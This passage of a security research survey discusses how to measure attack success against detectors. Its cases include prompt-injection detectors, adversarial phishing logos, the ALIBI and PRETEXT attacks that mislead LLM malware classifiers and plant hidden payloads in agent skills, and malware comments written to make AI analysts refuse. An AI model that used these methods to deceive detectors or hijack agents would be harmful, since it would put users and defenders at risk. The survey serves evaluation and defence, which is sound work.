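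The injections worked 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. Missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones:

| Detector | Target model | Missed attacks that worked | Caught attacks that worked | All attacks that were missed and worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 7B | 38% | 46% | 26% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 3B | 43% | 43% | 29% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 7B | 44% | 37% | 25% |
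| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 3B | 41% | 45% | 23% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 7B | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 3B | 44% | 18% | 42% |

The smallest detector caught only 11 attacks, so the low rates for those attacks mean little. For the other two detectors, the differences go in both directions, but the confidence intervals are about 20 percentage points wide, so a moderate difference could have been missed.

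ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of the injections, but only 26% to 29% were both missed and effective. Biswas also reports the miss rate among attacks that worked, which was 64% for ProtectAI-v2 on the larger model.

These success rates depend on the target model as well as the attack. In a smaller sample, instructions to write in a substitution cipher or in reverse worked only 8% of the time, perhaps because a small model can't carry them out. A more capable model might follow them more often, or it might detect the injection and refuse. An injection can also succeed without causing harm. Instructions to use emoji worked every time, but emoji in a summary are mostly a nuisance.

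### Phishing pages that still fool people

A phishing page has to deceive its visitors as well as the detector. In *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add faint patterns to logos. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the altered logos evaded detection up to 95% of the time when the attacker had trained against the same kind of detector. The best attack network evaded every detector in the study at least 42% of the time.

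The researchers then asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of logos from 1 (different) to 5 (similar), with five seconds for each pair. In the first study, 30 university students rated identical pairs 4 or 5 in 95% of answers. They rated pairs of an original and an altered logo 4 or 5 in 66% of answers and 1 or 2 in 10%.

In the second study, 287 online workers each rated the same 12 altered logos. The paper reports average ratings below 3 and concludes that people found the logos similar, but on the stated scale a rating below 3 means that they looked different. Either the scale was reversed in this study or the result contradicts the paper's conclusion.

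Both studies also asked people to compare two logos side by side, which phishing victims don't do. A visitor to a fake login page sees only one logo and wants to log in. People might notice a difference between two logos and still trust the page, or notice none and distrust the page for another reason.

Hao, Diwan and colleagues, in *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, tested whole pages instead. Their attack, LogoMorph, visibly changes a logo but keeps its general style, for example by setting the brand's name in a similar font or redrawing its emblem with an image generator. They also put 2,057 of Lee and colleagues' altered logos on pages and ran the complete PhishIntention detector on them. Only 113 pages, or 5.5%, evaded it. The change of detector probably explains part of the drop, since Lee and colleagues had trained their attack against other networks. The result still supports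 testing the whole system, as Roh and colleagues did.

In the main user study, 150 people each judged screenshots of 18 pages, half of them phishing pages. The phishing pages had LogoMorph logos for 100 participants and the original logos for the other 50. The researchers chose altered logos with similarities from 0.8 up to PhishIntention's threshold of 0.87, so that the logos evaded detection but stayed as recognisable as possible.

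| | Altered logos (100 people) | Original logos (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages recognised | 59% | 45% |
| Legitimate pages recognised | 79% | 75% |

The altered logos made phishing somewhat easier to spot, but people still accepted 41% of these phishing pages. They flagged the other 59%, but only 21% of the legitimate pages, whereas someone tossing a coin would flag both kinds equally often. Hao and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they call the 59% barely better than a coin toss.

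The difference between 59% and 45% is also less certain than the reported significance test suggests. The test appears to treat all 1,350 answers about phishing pages as independent, although each person gave nine of them. The group that saw altered logos also did slightly better on legitimate pages, so its members may simply have been more careful.

All the participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than in daily life. But they didn't see web addresses, and seeing them would have helped some participants. Either effect could be larger.

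### Why pixel change is a poor proxy

User studies are slow, so many researchers limit the change to an image's pixels and assume that people won't notice a small change. But people can notice small changes and accept large ones. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 85% of those with added typing errors. For three other kinds of alteration made in the laboratory, they recognised between 50% and 56%. The typing errors made pages easier to recognise, even though a wrong letter might change only 200 of the 900,000 pixels in a screenshot. LogoMorph's new fonts and redrawn emblems change a far larger share of a logo, and many people accepted them.

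A limit on the change per pixel, such as 8/255, excludes typing errors and new fonts because they turn white pixels black. Even moving a whole page sideways by one pixel can break the limit, because every edge moves, although nobody would notice. An evasion within a tight limit is therefore good evidence that the attack is hard to see. If no attack succeeds within the limit, an attacker may still find a larger change that people accept.

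People also judge a page by more than the part the attack altered. Among participants who correctly identified a page with a LogoMorph logo as phishing, 23% mentioned the logo. Another 36% mentioned features that the page had before the attack, such as its layout or spelling.

The detector's own similarity score is a somewhat better guide. In a separate study by Hao and colleagues, 100 people rated how well altered logos resembled their brands, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.41 for logos with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.7, 3.15 for 0.7 to 0.8, and 3.54 for 0.8 to 0.87. Ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 1.4, so a high similarity does not guarantee that a given person will accept a given logo. Logos with lower similarity evaded the detector more often, so attackers face a trade-off between fooling the detector and fooling people.

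### Success rules with several conditions

Some studies add conditions to the definition of success. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) attacks language models that read a summary of a program's contents and call the program benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. The attack adds text presenting the program as a legitimate security product. Strict ASR is the share of files that go from malicious to benign. Soft ASR counts any change from malicious to a milder verdict.

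The two rules correspond to two thresholds on a four-level score. Soft ASR measures evasion of a system that acts only on "malicious", and strict ASR measures evasion of one that acts on everything except "benign". The choice matters a great deal:

| Model | Strict ASR | Soft ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% |

None of the attack's files got past GPT-5.5 Pro if a "suspicious" verdict sends a file to an analyst who examines it promptly, but most got through if the system blocks only files with a "malicious" verdict.

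The choice between strict and soft ASR can change which attack looks better. Against Gemini, a story that the file was an academic sample had a strict ASR of 40.0% and a soft ASR of 68.6%. A story about an authorised security test had a strict ASR of 51.4% and a soft ASR of 60.0%. Each rate is based on only 35 files, so the reversal depends on a few of them.

Those 35 are the files that Gemini had classified as malicious before the attack, and Choi and colleagues use them for all three models. The soft ASRs of the other two may therefore include files that those models never classified as malicious. GPT-5.5 Pro classified nine files as "suspicious" both before and after the attack. If all nine are among the 35, at most 16 files were real downgrades, out of at most 26 that the model had classified as malicious, and its soft ASR would be no higher than 62%.

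Choi and colleagues did not run the altered files. They argue that the programs behave as before because the attack adds only data that the programs never execute. That is plausible for most files. But the attack adds a section to the file, as PhantomCall does, and the sandbox tests showed that an added section can break malware that reads data from fixed positions.

*PRETEXT* (Kaiser and Dhar, 2026) studies malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. It counts an attack as successful only if the detector's risk score stays below 20 out of 100, the agent carries out the hidden payload, and the agent also completes the harmless task that serves as cover. Against a fixed detector, the attack succeeded in 63.2%, 70.5% and 96.7% of runs, depending on the language model. Against a detector that learned from its mistakes, it succeeded in up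 to 77% of runs, although that detector also flagged between 18% and 62% of benign skills.

A combined rate like this describes the outcome well but doesn't separate its causes. Kaiser and Dhar used the same language model in the detector and as the agent under attack. The 96.7% could therefore reflect a detector that misses many attacks, an agent that readily follows the attacker's instructions, or both.

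*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) also requires the malware to escape human review. A second model ranks new files by how much they differ from the training data, and analysts examine the highest-ranked files, 500 in most experiments. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the malware benign and the file ranks too low for analysts to examine.

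A cutoff by rank keeps the analysts' workload constant, but the score needed to escape review changes with the other files. In Yang and colleagues' two datasets, one month brings 6,212 and 4,103 new files, so analysts who review the top 500 see 8% and 12% of them, respectively. A burst of unusual but harmless software could push malware with the same score out of the top 500. A large attack also exceeds what the analysts can review. If 2,000 altered files arrive together and take the top 2,000 places, 1,500 of them still escape.

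### When success rates can be multiplied

Each further condition shrinks the headline ASR. If $E$ means that an input evades the classifier, $W$ that it still works and $D$ that it gets past the other defences, then

$$P(E,W,D)=P(E)\,P(W\mid E)\,P(D\mid E,W).$$

Take 1,000 phishing pages. The first three rates below are invented, and the 41% comes from Hao and colleagues' study.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Pages left |
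|---|---|---|
| Evades the classifier | 90% | 900 |
| Still collects passwords | 80% | 720 |
| Is on no blocklist | 50% | 360 |
| Deceives a given visitor | 41% | 148 |

Together, the conditions reduce an ASR of 90% to a success rate of about 15%. But the last condition concerns a single visitor, and a phisher needs only some visitors to fall for a page. If each visitor independently has a 41% chance of being deceived, a page with five visitors deceives at least one of them 93% of the time.

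Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate comes from inputs that have already met the earlier conditions, or if the conditions are independent. PhantomCall's behaviour test meets this requirement fairly well, because the researchers ran only files that had evaded. LogoMorph's rates do not meet it, because the user study showed people only logos with a similarity of at least 0.8, while the 362 redrawn Amazon emblems, all of which evaded PhishIntention, had an average similarity of 0.67.

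Without information about how two conditions are related, their separate rates $a$ and $b$ give only a range for the share that meets both:

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

The possible number of files that beat both defences can span a wide range. ALIBI changed Gemini's verdict from malicious to benign on 30 of 50 files. Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, had missed 11 of the 50 originals and missed 10 more after the attack. Assuming Defender still missed the first 11, between 1 and 21 files beat both defences. Multiplying the two rates would give about 13.

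Evading the detector and still working as an attack are least likely to be independent when an attacker alters an input specifically to evade, because the same change can weaken the attack. Biswas tested this on 91 injections. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each injection, and Biswas kept the one the detector scored lowest, then tried it on the smaller target model.

| | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | ProtectAI-v2 |
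|---|---|---|
| Missed, originals | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Missed, paraphrases | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Worked, originals | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Worked, paraphrases | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Missed and worked, originals (estimate) | 23% | 25% |
| Missed and worked, paraphrases | 15.4% | 16.5% |

For Prompt-Guard-2, multiplying the paraphrases' miss rate by the originals' success rate would give 38%, two and a half times the measured 15.4%. The estimates for the originals also come from multiplication, which is reasonable for them because missed and caught originals worked about equally often.

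Paraphrasing raised the miss rate, the usual measure of evasion, to almost 99%, but fewer attacks seem to have both got past the detector and worked. With 91 injections, the drop is uncertain, and Biswas points out that a stronger attacker would do better. An obvious improvement would be to choose paraphrases by their effect on the target model as well as by their detector score.

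## Observation of deployed systems and certification tests

In a laboratory, researchers know which inputs are attacks and have the original, unaltered version of each one. Operators of a deployed system see only the inputs that arrive, and often learn that one was malicious only when someone reports it. Field data can still show which tricks attackers use and how often detectors miss them.

### Phishing pages from the field

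*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on real phishing pages. The researchers' crawler reached 6.1 million of the 15.7 million addresses reported between July 2021 and July 2023 to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which collects reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. They grouped similar screenshots, kept groups with more than 20 screenshots, labelled them by hand, and took at most 1,000 pages from each group. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

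All the detectors had the same brands in their reference lists, and their thresholds came from earlier work. The table gives results with the larger of two reference lists. It omits DynaPhish, whose web searches made it too expensive to run on every page.

| Detector | TPR, brands on the list (312,355 pages) | TPR, all brands (451,514 pages) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
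| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo has the highest TPR on all brands, but it flagged an even larger share of legitimate pages. PhishIntention flagged 0% of them, but the 2,500 legitimate pages are monthly snapshots of only 100 websites. If no site in a sample of 100 causes a false alarm, the true share of sites that do could still be about 3%.

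The detectors had done much better on curated data. In Roh and colleagues' experiment, PhishIntention flagged 87% of the unaltered pages at a threshold of 0.87. On the new data it flagged only 53% at 0.83, although a lower threshold should catch more. VisualPhishNet's developers had reported a TPR of about 93% at a 4% FPR. On the new data its TPR was lower and its FPR higher, so moving the threshold could not have closed the gap.

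Much of the gap comes from the reference lists. Only 110 of the 270 brands were on them, and a logo matcher can't recognise a brand it has no picture of. Adding recent logos raised Phishpedia's TPR on listed brands from 74.5% to 88.0%, so many of the earlier misses happened because a company had changed its logo and did not require deliberate evasion.

Ji and colleagues also examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. The table shows the results for the four detectors that use logos.

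| Missed pages | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishZoo | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo similar to the real one | 44.5% | 26.4% | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| No logo | 4.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Different colours | 5.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Text added to an image | 3.6% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 15.3% |
| Other visible differences | 26.9% | 38.3% | 18.2% | 40.9% |

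Leaving out the logo explains fewer than one miss in ten, but it is very effective against a logo matcher. The researchers tested this with pages from the 110 listed brands, placed on imitation domains. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the unaltered pages, 58.8% after several kinds of faint pixel change computed against other networks, and 11.4% of those without a logo. Removing the logo was the simplest change and reduced detection the most, though the study didn't test whether people would trust a login page without one.

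### Why a miss doesn't prove an evasion

An evasion counts toward the attack success rate (ASR) only if the detector flagged the original input. For a phishing page found in the field, nobody has the original or knows whether there was one. Ji and colleagues' data therefore give a miss rate but no ASR.

They also can't show what the phisher intended. An outdated logo may be an attempt to evade detection, or it may come from an old template that the phisher reused. About half the pages in the sample on which Ji and colleagues tested DynaPhish had no login form of the kind that DynaPhish and PhishIntention look for. Some phishers may have left the form out to avoid detection, while others may have preferred to collect passwords another way, such as through a QR code.

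Ji and colleagues see a possible sign of intent in the scores, because many convincing logos scored just below the threshold. For Phishpedia, whose threshold is 0.83, 190 of 206 logos had similarities between 0.6 and 0.83. This is weak evidence, because the range is wide and every missed page scores below the threshold by definition. For PhishZoo, they give a range of 0 to 40, which includes every possible miss because the threshold is 40. The evidence is better for EMD, where 64.4% of the missed pages scored within 0.01 of the threshold.

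Even that could happen by chance if most pages, caught or missed, score near 0.94. If phishers deliberately aimed below the threshold, many pages should score just below it and unusually few just above it, so checking for this also requires the scores of the caught pages. The phishers also can't have aimed at these exact versions of the main detectors, because the researchers retrained the detectors for the study.

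Field data also exclude attacks that nobody reported. This probably makes detectors look better than they are, because pages that fool both detectors and people are presumably the least likely to be reported. Suppose a detector catches 70% of 100,000 reported pages and 20% of another 50,000 that nobody reported. Its true TPR is 53%, but the TPR measured on reported pages alone is 70%. Dropping small groups of screenshots may have a similar effect, because it removes pages made for a few chosen victims.

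*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for deliberate evasion in the records of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector sent analysts 9,174 pages that it could not classify confidently. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Thirteen pages had no logo.

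They concluded that phishers probably rely on low-effort tricks and educated guesses, but said that only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. In slides on the study, Apruzzese (2023) describes the uncertain pages as close to the decision boundary. The sample would therefore miss any attack that pushed a page's score far below the boundary, because that page would have got through automatically without an analyst seeing it.

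### A file router in Gmail

A classifier's error can let malware through even if the classifier does not itself label files as malicious. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind attacked Magika, Gmail's file-type classifier. Gmail first checks an attachment for known signatures. It then uses Magika and some simpler tools to route the attachment to a specialised scanner, because running every scanner on every file would take too many resources. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

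The researchers could mount a white-box attack because Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used. The few-byte changes described earlier could break a file, so they then allowed only edits that kept the format valid, such as changes to comments. Changing at most 13 bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of files in seven common formats, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

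These rates measure how often files were assigned the wrong type, not how often malware was delivered. To test the whole system, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and sent it to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, since Gmail seemed to use the extension to choose a scanner. The description of this test doesn't include the result for the same file with its extension removed but its original bytes intact, so it is unclear how much the byte changes contributed.

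Keeping the model secret helped only a little. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random start, attacks that changed ten bytes to evade one version also worked on another 35% of the time. An attacker who trained many substitute models could get close to the white-box success rate. Adversarial training against 15-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

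The defence Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. As a result, an attacker cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the network's input. Even with 512 substitute models and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time.

Comparing this with 90% at 13 bytes would exaggerate the benefit, because the attacker in the 90% result knew the model's parameters and this one did not. The fairer comparison is with an undefended secret model attacked through many substitutes. The researchers also warn that an attacker with full access to the system or a very large number of queries could still succeed.

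They doubt that the number of changed bytes measures difficulty well. Limits on changes make sense for photographs because a person decides what a picture shows and might notice heavy alterations. Malware is malicious if it does harm, whatever a person thinks of its bytes, and changing 1,000 bytes in a hidden comment is no more noticeable than changing ten. Attackers already use tools that rewrite most of a file.

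The researchers keep the byte count as a measure because success with very few bytes reveals a weak model, and because the count helps to compare defences. The count also has to be judged against a total, since thirteen bytes are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes but 0.8% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads.

### Likely attacks or the strongest attack

Researchers disagree about whether evaluations should assume attackers as capable as these. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that tests should account for what an attack costs and what attackers usually do, because security can only make attacks more expensive and criminals choose the cheapest method that works. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his team should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already get through.

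Attackers of deployed systems also lack much of what laboratory attacks assume. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before a content classifier matters, and usually can't tell which check stopped the post. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can rarely query. Defending these detectors against gradient attacks requires substantial resources and may bring little benefit if nobody uses such attacks.

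The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries had two members and finished after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and needed 12 days. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, since they deliberately waited to see how others did. The fourth team automated its queries, which probably took little human effort.

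The argument for testing with the strongest attack is that attackers adapt. Phishers may use simple tricks only because they still work, and a defence that stops those tricks gives phishers a reason to try something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must hold against future attacks as well as existing ones. It circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all seven of which had looked sound under weaker tests.

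An attack that takes a lot of work can also become easy once someone publishes a tool for it. The Gmail experiment shows that a gradient attack is sometimes the easier option, because making Magika misclassify a file took less work than writing a PDF that would evade the specialised scanner, but it doesn't show that any criminal has used such an attack.

The two sides are measuring different quantities. If a share $w_a$ of attackers uses attack $a$, and the detector misses a share $M_a$ of those attacks, then

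$$M_{\text{expected}}=\sum_a w_a M_a,\qquad M_{\text{worst}}=\max_a M_a.$$

Suppose 95% of phishers copy a page unchanged, 4.9% remove the logo and 0.1% use gradient-based attacks, and the detector misses 10%, 85% and 98% of these pages, respectively. The expected miss rate is 14% and the worst-case rate is 98%. If a new tool changes the shares to 76%, 4% and 20%, the expected rate rises to 31% while the worst-case rate stays the same.

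In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024) found a similar contrast in experiments. Realistic, low-effort attacks reduced detection by 3% to 10%, and some detectors withstood the most realistic ones. Altering both the website and the detector's internal description of it could reduce the detection rate from 95% to zero, but few phishers could access that description.

An operator deciding which weakness to fix first needs the expected rate. A developer who says that a defence is robust should report the strongest attack that the stated limits allow, since the expected rate can be low because nobody has seriously attacked the defence. The shares $w_a$ also come from field data, which has the gaps described above, and they describe attackers who face today's defences.

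### When an AI analyst refuses

Some security tools now ask a language model to read suspicious code, and the model may refuse to answer. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), published by the security company ESET, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine to install a program that downloads more malware. The script's author added a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The comment does nothing when the script runs, but a model that reads it might refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code.

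The intent is much clearer here than in a blurred logo, because the comment has no other plausible purpose, but we don't know whether it worked. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples that the security company Cisco Talos had collected, all containing text aimed at AI analysts. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so the average over all the techniques would be lower.

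Fetterman also points out that such text must be readable to affect the model, so defenders can always search for it. They would still need to measure false alarms, because harmless files about AI security can contain similar text.

Whether a refusal counts as a detection or an evasion depends on the system's rule for handling refusals. Suppose a model flags 60% of malicious scripts, refuses to judge 30% and passes 10%. For benign scripts, the figures are 1%, 2% and 97%.

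| What the system does after a refusal | Malicious scripts let through | Benign scripts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the script | 10% | 3% |
| Lets it through | 40% | 1% |
| Sends it to an analyst | 10%, plus any the analyst misses | 1%, plus any the analyst blocks by mistake |

Under the first rule, a comment that causes a refusal gets the malware blocked. Under the second, the refusal counts as a successful evasion. Under the third, it takes time to review, and a company that scans a million benign scripts a day would have 20,000 refusals to review. Moving a threshold doesn't help, because a refusal has no score. As with strict and soft ASR, the number of successful evasions depends on what the system does with each answer, so a study should report refusals separately and state which rule it uses.

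### Certification by attack type

Biometric certification has a rule for such non-answers and limits the success of each type of attack separately. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, publishes the *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) for products that recognise people by face, fingerprint, voice or iris. Its laboratories present fakes to a complete product and count how often it accepts them as the real person. This is impersonation, so a stricter threshold helps the defender.

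The main measure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks of one type that the product accepts. Fakes made in the same way count as one type. Laboratories test 15 people with 14 types, six from an easier level and eight from a harder one. The vendor chooses the threshold in advance, and the product must meet its claimed false-accept rate at that threshold.

For biometric parts of login devices, the IAPAR must be at most 15% or 7% for each type of attack, depending on the certificate. For software that compares a selfie with an identity document, it must be at most 7% for each type and less than 4% across all attacks.

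The FIDO Alliance also limits false rejections of genuine users to 5% or 7%, so a vendor can't pass by setting a threshold that rejects nearly everyone. An attack fails if the product can't capture a usable sample of the fake, and repeated failures to capture a genuine user count as a false rejection. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*, the 2023 edition of the international standard introduced a rate that combines accepted fakes and rejected genuine users.

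A limit on the worst type catches weaknesses that an average ASR would hide. Suppose a product accepts 1% of the fakes for 13 types and 40% for the fourteenth. With equal numbers of each type, the average is 3.8%, which meets the 4% limit, but an attacker who knows about the fourteenth type will use it. A product that accepts 6% of every type meets the 7% limit for the worst type but exceeds the 4% limit for the average. Selfie software must meet both limits, which excludes products with one serious weakness or many moderate ones.

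The worst of 14 measured rates is also more sensitive to chance than their average. Suppose each person presents each type of fake ten times, for 150 attacks per type, and the product's true IAPAR is 5% for every type. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one measured rate exceeds 7% is about 86%. A vendor therefore has to aim well below the limit, as the FIDO Alliance expects. Researchers who report the worst of many attacks on a malware detector face the same problem, so they need enough files for each attack.

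Even with a 7% limit, an attacker has a fair chance of succeeding over several attempts. Selfie systems must stop after five attempts, but the laboratories switch this rule off during testing. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 30% of the time. Repeated attempts with the same mask are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower.

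The certificates cover only the types of attack that the laboratories try. An attacker might skip the camera and feed a fake video straight into the software. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors of selfie software to document their protections against this, but the laboratory checks only the documents. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes overall system security.
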